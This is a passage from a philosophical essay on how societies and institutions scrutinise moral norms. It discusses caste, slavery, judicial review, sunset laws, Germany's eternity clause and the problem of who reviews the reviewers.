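Scrutiny could also undo good norms. If every review has a 5% chance of wrongly repealing a good norm, the norm has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty reviews, and it would be reckless to expose the abolition of slavery to that risk.

Whether reviews do more good than harm depends partly on how many norms are bad to begin with. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 norms and repeal 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones:

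| Bad norms among the 1,000 | Bad norms repealed | Good norms repealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 |
| 10 | 8 | About 50 |

If all norms matter equally, the same reviewers improve a legal code with 100 bad norms but damage one with only 10. They would do better to focus on norms they have reason to suspect, such as those that burden people who had no say in making them.

People can also examine a norm without suspending it. A court can hear arguments against a law while the police go on enforcing it, and students can debate slavery without any legislature voting on it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even true beliefs become dead dogma if nobody has to defend them. Discussion can remind people why slavery was abolished, while a supermajority rule makes abolition difficult to repeal. Ivanković and Kudlek think some wrongs, including slavery, are so harmful that people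 may be justified in opposing them rigidly.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), a paper on Kitcher's theory of moral progress, suggests that past moral inquiry can settle some questions, at least provisionally, so that later inquiry can build on the answers. But defenders of slavery also thought their question was settled, and the US House of Representatives refused for eight years to discuss petitions against slavery. Abolition has a better claim to be settled, because former slaveholders could vote, publish and campaign against abolition for most of the period after they lost their slaves.

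### Whether moral reasoning causes progress

Continuing scrutiny would be pointless if moral reasoning never changed anything important. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They examine the claim that it does so directly, meaning that a whole society improves because so many individuals reason their way to better beliefs.

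Their main example is a theory by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think people revise their views when they notice they have judged similar cases differently. Kumar and Campbell cite experiments in which participants judged whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Participants were more likely to rate pushing someone and flipping a switch the same way if they read about pushing first. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations also fit these results, and that the effect is small. In one study, the order of the cases changed the average rating of the switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who stops believing that slavery is just has to reverse a judgement completely.

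Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and kept their new beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to study reasoning in everyday life and follow the same individuals over time. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that does this.

Historical cases are even harder to interpret. Kumar and Campbell argue that people became less racist or homophobic partly because they learned more about the groups concerned and then reasoned from what they had learned. Rehren and Blunden explain what evidence this would require:

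- The people who learned the facts must be the ones whose moral beliefs improved. If 40 people in a group of 100 learn the facts and 40 improve their beliefs, these could be the same 40 people or two sets with nobody in common.
- The learning must come first. People who have already become friendlier towards a group may seek out its members and learn about them afterwards.
- No third factor may explain both changes. People who carry phones in their breast pockets might have more lung cancer because their other pockets hold cigarettes. Similarly, education or rising incomes could make people both better informed and more tolerant.
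- Reasoning must be what connects the facts to the new beliefs. Contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and knowledge seems to matter less.

Nobody collected such data during past episodes of moral progress, so Rehren and Blunden consider the historical argument a failure for now. They don't claim that reasoning has no effect. They also set aside its indirect effects, which occur when a few people reason their way to a new view that then spreads through law, prestige or conformity.

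Scrutiny of institutions usually depends on these indirect effects. Shantha's challenge to the prison manuals succeeded without most Indians having to reconsider anything. The order of events is on record and the judges published their reasons, so the link between the challenge and the rule change is much easier to trace than a change in mass opinion. The case is good evidence that scrutiny can change a rule, but weaker evidence that scrutiny usually improves rules, because apartheid's planners also reasoned their way to the homelands policy.

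### Life without moral struggle

Frank asks whether progress would stop if people no longer had to struggle to do the right thing. She imagines a "moral Shangri-La" in which technology makes good behaviour easy. When an office worker starts writing a spiteful email, sensors in the keyboard detect stress, and the worker smells apple pie and sees a reminder to do yoga. A daily drug called Empathico helps people imagine each earthquake victim as an individual.

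Frank considers four ways moral struggle might contribute to progress. Guilt can make people think about their values. Distress can make them act, as when nurses who cannot do what they believe is right become whistleblowers. Inner conflict may have helped inspire new methods such as nonviolent resistance. Hard choices may keep people from becoming complacent about themselves and their institutions.

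Frank nevertheless concludes that progress does not require struggle, although Sauer reports her as holding the opposite view. A doctor whose device prompts a warm greeting has more attention left for deciding whether a patient with mild dementia can refuse life-saving treatment. People who treat one group well may also notice that they treat a similar group badly. Frank thinks this happened when wider acceptance of gay people was followed by more concern for transgender people. Rehren and Blunden consider the influence of this kind of reasoning about similar cases unproven.

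Frank assumes that the technologies get morality right, which proponents of scrutiny question. Suppose a prison warden feels uneasy about giving the cleaning work to certain castes, and calming lights remove the unease. The warden would have more attention for other duties but less reason to question the rule. Frank's conclusion may be correct for a society that has offloaded good norms, but a society that has offloaded bad ones might not discover that they are bad.

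Struggle is not a reliable guide either, because people also feel guilty about breaking bad rules. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels wicked for helping Jim escape from slavery. His discomfort could have started him thinking, but his conscience reflected the slaveholders' morality.

### Standards for judging caste

All critics learn much of their morality from the institutions they criticise, just as Huckleberry Finn learned his conscience from a slave society. So they need a standard that does more than repeat what those institutions taught them. That standard cannot be closeness to present opinion, because even aimless change that led to present opinion would then look like progress.

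If moral truths exist independently of what anyone believes, caste would have been wrong even if everyone had accepted it. But critics would still need a way to discover these truths, and defenders of the *Manusmriti* also claimed an authority higher than human opinion. Sauer doubts that such truths exist. He argues that if they did, moral experts should have discovered surprising basic values, as physicists discovered surprising laws, but people almost everywhere already agree on basic values. He regards disputes about who deserves moral concern as disputes about membership. Even if he is right, agreement on basic values does not settle whether caste is wrong, because people who agree that suffering is bad can still disagree about whose suffering counts.

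Critics could instead test a norm against their society's other principles. *Hayek's Humean Heritage* traces this approach to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that people must start from the customs of common life and can reject one custom only by appealing to others. India's judges could do this in 2024 because the prison manuals conflicted with the constitution. The test would have been far less useful in a village where religion, work and marriage all assumed that some people ranked above others. A society that professes equality but practises caste could also become consistent by abandoning its commitment to equality.

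The lawyer Timothy Sandefur makes a similar point against Hayek in Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009). He argues that judging a tradition requires principles the tradition did not generate. Ambedkar used such principles when he judged caste by the ideals of liberty, equality and fraternity, which he did not take from the Shastras.

Hayek also wanted laws to apply in general terms, without singling anyone out. Peped's *Friedrich Hayek and Liberalism* reports the criticism that oppressive laws can pass this test if their drafters are ingenious enough. For example, a village could reserve its well for families who have never tanned leather, without mentioning caste.

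A more direct method is to ask the people a norm affects whether it harms them. Dalits could describe beatings, lost wages and long walks for water, but a Brahmin might sincerely report distress at sharing a well. One way to compare these reports is to ask which harms would remain if people stopped believing in ritual pollution. The Brahmin's distress would disappear, but Dalits would still have to walk a long way for water if the well stayed closed to them. This comparison does not work for every harm, since humiliation depends partly on what people believe. Asking people about harm also fails if those who suffer are afraid to speak or have come to think they deserve no better.

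Kitcher proposes judging moral changes by a fair procedure, an imagined conversation in which everyone affected takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. A change counts as progressive if people would keep endorsing it as such conversations continued. Untouchability would almost certainly fail this test, since its defenders would have to justify it to Dalits as equals. A believer in caste could object that the rules of the conversation already assume the conclusion.

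Kitcher worries about people who accept unjust limits on their own lives, a condition he calls "false consciousness". His example is women who agree that certain ambitions are not for them. Because nobody complains in such cases, he recommends that societies periodically reassess these limits.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that Kitcher cannot justify this recommendation if the procedure alone determines what counts as progress. If no one complains, the conversation has no problem to solve. Pointing out that women acquired their beliefs under male authority does not help, because they might have reached the same beliefs had they been free. Kitcher therefore has to either give up the duty to reassess or accept a standard from outside the conversation.

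Accepting an outside standard seems better. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures that define a just result from those that only tend to find one. A criminal trial is the second kind, because a jury can convict an innocent person. If Kitcher's conversation is a fallible way of finding harm or injustice, periodic review makes sense for the same reason doctors screen people without symptoms. Under caste, many Dalits did complain, and higher castes ignored or punished them, so silence was often not the problem.

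Untouchability fails all these tests if the society has some principle of equality that it contradicts. Marriage within a caste is harder to judge. A couple happy with the match may report no harm, and the constitution leaves people free to choose a spouse of their own caste. But a daughter whose family threatens her for choosing someone else is clearly harmed. Critics can be more confident when standards with different weaknesses lead to the same conclusion, as they do about untouchability. People also rarely all learn the same lesson from an institution. If a well is reserved for higher castes, a child who can use it may learn that she is pure, while a child who has to walk further for water has a reason to question the rule.

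### Offloading that leaves room for criticism

People could not function if they examined every norm every day, so some offloading is unavoidable. Ivanković and Kudlek offer a way to distinguish its better forms in their work on nudges, which steer people through mental shortcuts but leave other options open. They argue that a nudge towards helping others is compatible with moral progress if it improves behaviour without making moral reasoning worse. To do this, it should be easy to resist, not hide the moral reasons for the action, and save people's limited attention.

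A hotel sign saying that other guests reuse their towels meets these conditions, since guests can ignore it and can guess that it is meant to save resources. Street lighting that reduces aggression is more doubtful, because passers-by may not notice it, let alone work out its purpose. Ivanković and Kudlek assume that people already agree on the aim, so their conditions don't identify bad aims, though they can help show whether people could discover a bad aim.

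Criteria for judging norms, such as whether they save attention or are easy to resist, need some changes before they can apply to institutions. Saving attention does not separate good norms from bad ones, because apartheid's pass laws also saved clerks a great deal of thought. Some norms should be hard to resist, since a ban on slavery would be useless if employers could ignore it. For scrutiny, it matters more that people can object without being punished, even if they have to obey in the meantime.

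| Practice | Easy to resist? | Reasons visible? | Safe to criticise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel towel sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calming street lights | Only for those who notice | Often not | Yes |
| Ban on slavery in a democracy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Caste code enforced by shunning | No | Yes, in religious teaching | No |

The caste code shows why giving public reasons for a rule is not enough. Priests openly explained why they considered contact with Dalits polluting, but a villager who disputed the explanation could lose every neighbour's help.

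Ivanković and Kudlek also worry that nudges and social norms could strengthen each other until people find it hard to dissent. The towel sign works by telling guests what others do, and a notice saying that most families marry within their caste could work in the same way. Ivanković and Kudlek accept some rigidity where it prevents serious harm, but suggest that governments using nudges may also need to encourage public debate about the nudges' aims. Hotel guests can easily discuss towels among themselves, but villagers discussing the well will learn much less about the harm their rule does if they exclude Dalits from the meeting.

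## Ways of building scrutiny into institutions

If a village keeps Dalits out of its meetings, they can wait to be invited or make its rules hard to enforce until the other villagers have to listen. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who studies how people came to condemn slavery, thinks resistance can correct moral errors that argument does not.

### Protest by the people harmed

According to Anderson, people who can enforce their wishes without answering to anyone tend to confuse what they want with what is right. White abolitionists in the United States appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Many slaveholders accepted both principles but denied that either one ruled out slavery. They claimed that slaves were content and better treated than Northern workers, who could lose their jobs in a recession.

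In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), Anderson points to better evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, but free workers did not go south and ask for an owner. Slaves also broke tools and left plantations without passes, which made it harder to believe they accepted their situation. Even sincere opponents of slavery needed correcting. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but his emancipation plan would have kept most slaves waiting for decades.

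Resistance sometimes won concessions. Drawing on Anderson's work, the philosopher Agnes Tam reports in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that authorities in the French Caribbean and the American South responded to unrest by giving slaves Saturday afternoons off and the right to complain formally about abusive masters. After emancipation, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work. Anderson argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

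Protest is also dangerous and often fails. Nearly 60,000 slaves rebelled in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, but colonial militias defeated them within eleven days, and the authorities executed more than 300. The rebellion probably hastened Parliament's decision to abolish slavery in 1833, but it could not end slavery by itself. The 80,000 Hours podcast summarises the historian Christopher Brown's view that slaves rebelled in many civilisations, but that the first lasting moral campaign against slavery began in eighteenth-century Britain.

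People can protest for bad causes too. White Southerners used boycotts and violence to end Reconstruction, and many of them felt oppressed by federal rule. Anderson can reasonably reply that protest corrects bias when it comes from people with less power, but opponents often disagree about who has less power. Criticism can also make people defensive. Anderson observes in *Can We Talk?* that people who hear a complaint as an attack on their own group resist looking at the facts.

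A more serious objection is that animals, young children and future people cannot organise a protest. But Britain's Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822 and limited children's factory work in 1833, mainly because other people spoke for them. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) looks for lessons that campaigners against animal farming could use on animals' behalf.

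People who speak for others bring their own biases. White abolitionists tended to ask for pity and protection, and Black abolitionists had to correct them by demanding equal political and legal rights. Animals and future generations cannot correct their advocates in this way. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can investigate public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block their decisions.

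### Reasons from inside the group

Tam thinks Anderson overlooks people who know that a practice is wrong but follow it because their group expects them to. During segregation, some restaurant and hotel owners would have made more money by serving Black customers, but other white people would have thought them disloyal. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act, presumably because a law that bound all their competitors would remove this risk.

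Better moral arguments would not have helped the owners much. Tam proposes "We"-reasoning, in which members of a group persuade one another that a practice betrays what the group stands for. Her main example is Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807. In her view, most Britons had long known slavery was cruel but accepted the trade as necessary to national prosperity and glory. Campaigners addressed them as fellow Britons and called the trade a national sin. They argued that British freedom meant freedom from arbitrary power, whereas the planters said it meant freedom to trade. They also had Lord Mansfield's 1772 ruling that a master could not force a slave to leave England, which many people took to mean that slavery was contrary to English tradition.

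Tam's account explains why the campaigners talked so much about Britain, but it is hard to test, because we can't tell from a signature on a petition whether the signer acted from patriotism or compassion. The method also works only if some members already object. Tam concedes that outsiders have no standing in this kind of argument, and that nothing prompts a change if all the insiders are ignorant or afraid.

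Appeals to a group's identity can support bad norms as well as good ones. Appeals to national honour helped justify the slave trade before they helped end it, and Afrikaner nationalists later presented apartheid as necessary to their people's survival.

### Judging what an alternative would cost

People may also keep a practice because they think life without it would be ruinous. For most of history, free people took slavery for granted as the only way to produce more than a bare living. Charlie Blunden's *It's Only Natural!* (2025) argues that such a practice stops seeming inevitable when people judge more accurately how much they would lose by giving it up. Other philosophers had already discussed this change, which Blunden calls "denaturalization", and he tries to specify what it involves.

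He models institutions as coordination games, in which nobody gains by changing alone, like the families who bound their daughters' feet. He then asks how much people would receive under another arrangement and whether it would be stable. A simplified example uses invented incomes for free people in a slave society, each of whom would give up at most 10% of their income to end slavery:

| | Income with slavery | Income they expect without it | Income they expect after seeing wage labour tried |
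|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary household | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Planter | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |

At first the ordinary household and the planter both expect to lose 40%, so both oppose abolition. After the trials the ordinary household expects to lose only 5% and supports abolition, although its moral beliefs have not changed. The planter expects to lose 30% and still opposes it. The trials therefore end slavery if ordinary households decide, but not if planters do. Paying each planter 200 would reduce the planters' loss to 10% and remove their objection. Parliament did something similar in 1833, when it granted slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave the slaves nothing.

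The table leaves out the slaves, as Blunden does, because his account concerns the people whose opinions decided the law. The slaves had always had reason to want abolition.

Before 1833, planters and officials had tried wage labour in Barbados, Trinidad and Sierra Leone, and farm output in Venezuela had flourished as the number of slaves there fell. British members of Parliament cited such cases in the abolition debates. Some supporters of abolition expected Caribbean sugar production to rise and were disappointed, so their new judgement was partly too optimistic. Blunden warns that such optimism can cause a backlash, but he thinks wage labour served Britain well enough in the long run for abolition to last.

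Better information about wage labour is probably not the whole explanation. Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the start of the organised campaign in the late 1780s to conditions created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. The trials may better explain why Parliament was willing to act in 1833 than why the campaign began.

An institution can use Blunden's idea by letting one district try a different rule and publishing what happens. But accurate figures sometimes give people a reason to keep the unjust practice. If the ordinary household had learned that it really would lose 40%, the trial would have strengthened the household's opposition. People who profit from a practice may also invent new moral arguments for it once they can no longer call it necessary. Some historians think this is why explicit moral defences of slavery became common so late.

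### Courts that can strike down laws

A trial district needs a government willing to experiment. Judicial review lets one person challenge a norm without the government's agreement, by asking a court whether a law violates the constitution.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2017) considered a complaint from a person who had been registered as a girl at birth, had an atypical set of chromosomes and identified as neither female nor male. The registry office refused to record that, and three lower courts upheld the refusal. The Constitutional Court held that a state that requires people to register a gender must offer a positive entry for those who are neither. It gave parliament until the end of 2018 to change the law, and parliament added the entry "diverse". Unlike South Africa's race boards, which could only decide which category Sandra Laing belonged in, the German judges could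 question the list of categories.

Courts can review a law only when someone brings a case, and only about 2% of constitutional complaints in Germany succeed. Judges also test a law against their own understanding of the constitution. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Section 175 of the criminal code, which made sex between men a crime, in the harsher version the Nazis had introduced in 1935. The judges reasoned that homosexual acts violated the moral law, citing the teaching of the two main churches. West German courts convicted about 50,000 men under Section 175 before the Bundestag legalised most sex between adult men in 1969.

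Critics also object that judges take decisions that belong to voters. Brigitte Zypries, a former German justice minister, quotes a cabinet colleague who said that judges who want to make laws should get elected to the Bundestag. This objection is strongest where legislators answer to everyone the law affects, since judges also settle their disagreements by voting. It is weaker where legislators have a personal interest in the rule.

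One such rule denied German seats in the European Parliament to any party with less than 5% of the vote, which protected the larger parties that had passed it. The German Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2011 (*Decisions published in the official digest*). The Bundestag then passed a 3% threshold, which the court struck down in 2014. In that year's European election, an animal-protection party and a neo-Nazi party each won a seat.

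### Laws that expire

Legislators can also force themselves to reconsider a law by giving it an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson proposed this for every law in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He argued that the dead had no right to bind the living, so every constitution and statute should lapse after 19 years. He did not think the power to repeal was enough, because bribery, factions and unequal representation could keep a majority from using it.

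Madison replied that people could not safely buy property or make long-term plans if the laws they relied on were about to lapse, and that each deadline would set off a dangerous struggle. He added that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones built and borrowed for.

An expiry date requires a law's supporters to win a vote to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win a vote to end it. This helps opponents of good laws as much as opponents of bad ones. If the Thirteenth Amendment had been set to expire after 19 years, Congress and the states would have had to renew the abolition of slavery in 1884. Renewal by the usual procedure would have needed 29 of the 38 states, so the eleven former Confederate states could have blocked it. Virginia's 1662 law on hereditary slavery would also have come up for renewal under such a rule, but the planters who dominated the assembly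 could have renewed it.

The record of expiry dates is mixed:

- **Britain's emergency terrorism law:** Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. It renewed or re-enacted the law for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent one.
- **American surveillance:** Congress repeatedly extended the section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, opponents used the next deadline, in 2015, to end bulk collection.
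- **Texas agencies:** Since 1977 most Texas state agencies have faced abolition unless the legislature renews them, usually every twelve years. A commission with its own staff reviews them first. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more.

Colorado had passed the first general law of this kind in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by the early 1980s. About a third later suspended or repealed theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few agencies being closed. A deadline seems to produce a real review when someone has the staff to do it or new information to add. Otherwise renewal is easy, as when Congress renewed preclearance in 2006 without updating its formula.

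### Designs for known biases

Courts and deadlines help people examine a norm that already exists, but an institution can also make some errors less likely from the start. Sauer proposes "reflexive" institutions for this purpose. He suggests hiding authors' names from journal reviewers and removing personal details from applications. He also sees the separation of powers as a society's protection against its own irrational moments.

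Field trials of anonymous job applications have had opposite results. In Gothenburg, Sweden, women and people of non-Western origin were more likely to get an interview when employers could not see who they were. In a French trial in 2010 and 2011, anonymity reduced the chance of an interview for immigrants, their children and residents of poor neighbourhoods from about one in ten to one in 22. The French firms had agreed to take part, and many had apparently been making allowances for disadvantaged applicants, which they could no longer do. A procedure designed to counter the average person's bias can therefore harm people when the officials who use it have a different bias.

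Sauer also recognises that such institutions are hard to establish. The case for them usually takes time and statistics to explain, but the people who have to approve them mostly judge by intuition, the weakness these institutions are meant to correct. A defender of an unjust rule can often make a simpler case.

### Clauses that nobody may repeal

Some constitutions protect a norm by removing the power to repeal it. Article 1 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Article 1 or in Article 20, which establishes democracy. The drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The Reichstag passed it by the two-thirds majority that the old constitution required, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies.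 In its judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) called Article 79(3) an "eternity guarantee" that binds even legislators amending the constitution.

Permanent clauses are a hard case for anyone who wants continuing scrutiny, which requires a real possibility of change. If such a clause contains a mistake, no majority can lawfully correct it. Lawmakers have also tried to protect bad norms from amendment. Until 1808 the US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and an amendment Congress proposed in 1861 would have protected slavery permanently.

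But people can question a norm that they have no power to repeal. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 November 2009* (2009) upheld a ban on a rally in the town of Wunsiedel in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy. The ban rested on a law against publicly glorifying Nazi rule in a way that violates its victims' dignity. The court also held that citizens do not have to share the constitution's values and may call for changes to its basic principles. A German philosopher can therefore publish a book against the whole idea of human dignity, even though the Bundestag could not act on it.

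Such a book could still influence how judges apply the clause. In 1977 the Constitutional Court ruled that dignity requires prisoners serving life sentences to have a real chance of release. The German people can also replace the Basic Law with a new constitution under Article 146, but the court has not decided whether that constitution could abandon dignity.

A defender of scrutiny can probably accept a permanent clause if it protects people's ability to object, including their ability to object to the clause itself. Repealing such a clause could destroy the means of correcting other mistakes, including the repeal. This reason doesn't apply to a clause that makes a religion or a racial hierarchy permanent.

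Even then, permanence is a gamble. Let *w* be the chance that the norm is wrong, and *r* the chance that a future majority would wrongly repeal it. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, a permanent clause is the safer choice only when

w < r

The drafters have to estimate *w* themselves and are likely to underestimate it for a norm they grew up with. In 1949 the Germans had an unusually good reason to put *r* high.

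Permanent wording does not guarantee good decisions either. The dignity clause had been in force for eight years when the court upheld Section 175.

### Who reviews the reviewers

The judges of 1957 had learned their morality from the same schools, churches and laws as everyone else. A second body could review the court, but its members would have learned theirs in the same way, and somebody would have to review them too. If premise 1 is right, each new reviewing body can preserve a bad norm as well as a good one.

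*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) offers a partial solution by judging a moral change on how people reached it instead of assuming that the result is right. The result deserves more confidence if they used a method that reduces bias, such as hearing from those the norm burdens. This helps to compare reviewing bodies, but someone still has to recognise the bias. The German judges of 1957 heard from the two convicted men who had brought the case and from several experts, and still upheld the law.

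Instead of forming a chain with no natural end, reviewers can check one another. Courts can strike down statutes, legislators can change the law that courts apply, voters can replace legislators, and journalists can report on all of them. This helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a court, a legislature and a newspaper each miss 60% of bad norms. If their failures are independent, together they miss only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But suppose all three share the prejudices behind half of the bad norms and miss every one of those, while each independently misses 20% of the rest. Each still misses 60% overall, but together they now miss just over 50%.

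Giving institutions separate buildings and budgets achieves little if their members all had the same upbringing. Reviewers are more independent when they come from different groups, especially those burdened by the norm under review. Institutions also need protection from one another. For example, South Africa's Appellate Division defended Coloured voters until the government enlarged the court and the Senate.

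The history of Section 175 is modest evidence that it helps to have a second way to change a law. The Constitutional Court refused to act, but the Bundestag changed the law twelve years later. In 2017 the Bundestag also quashed the old convictions, after many of the convicted men had died.

Extra reviewers can also remove good norms by mistake. If any of three bodies can repeal a good norm alone, and each has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, the norm has a 14% chance of being lost. One solution is to let some bodies raise a question without deciding it. Under Britain's Human Rights Act of 1998, senior judges can declare that a statute violates human rights, but the statute stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. In 2003 the judges made such a declaration about a law that did not recognise a transgender woman's marriage. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled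 against Britain on the same subject, and Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

A court's declaration that a law violates rights is easier for a legislature to ignore when the people it would help lack political power. In 2007 a Scottish court declared that Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated their rights. Parliament has kept the ban for its own elections, and the prisoners cannot vote against the members who support it.
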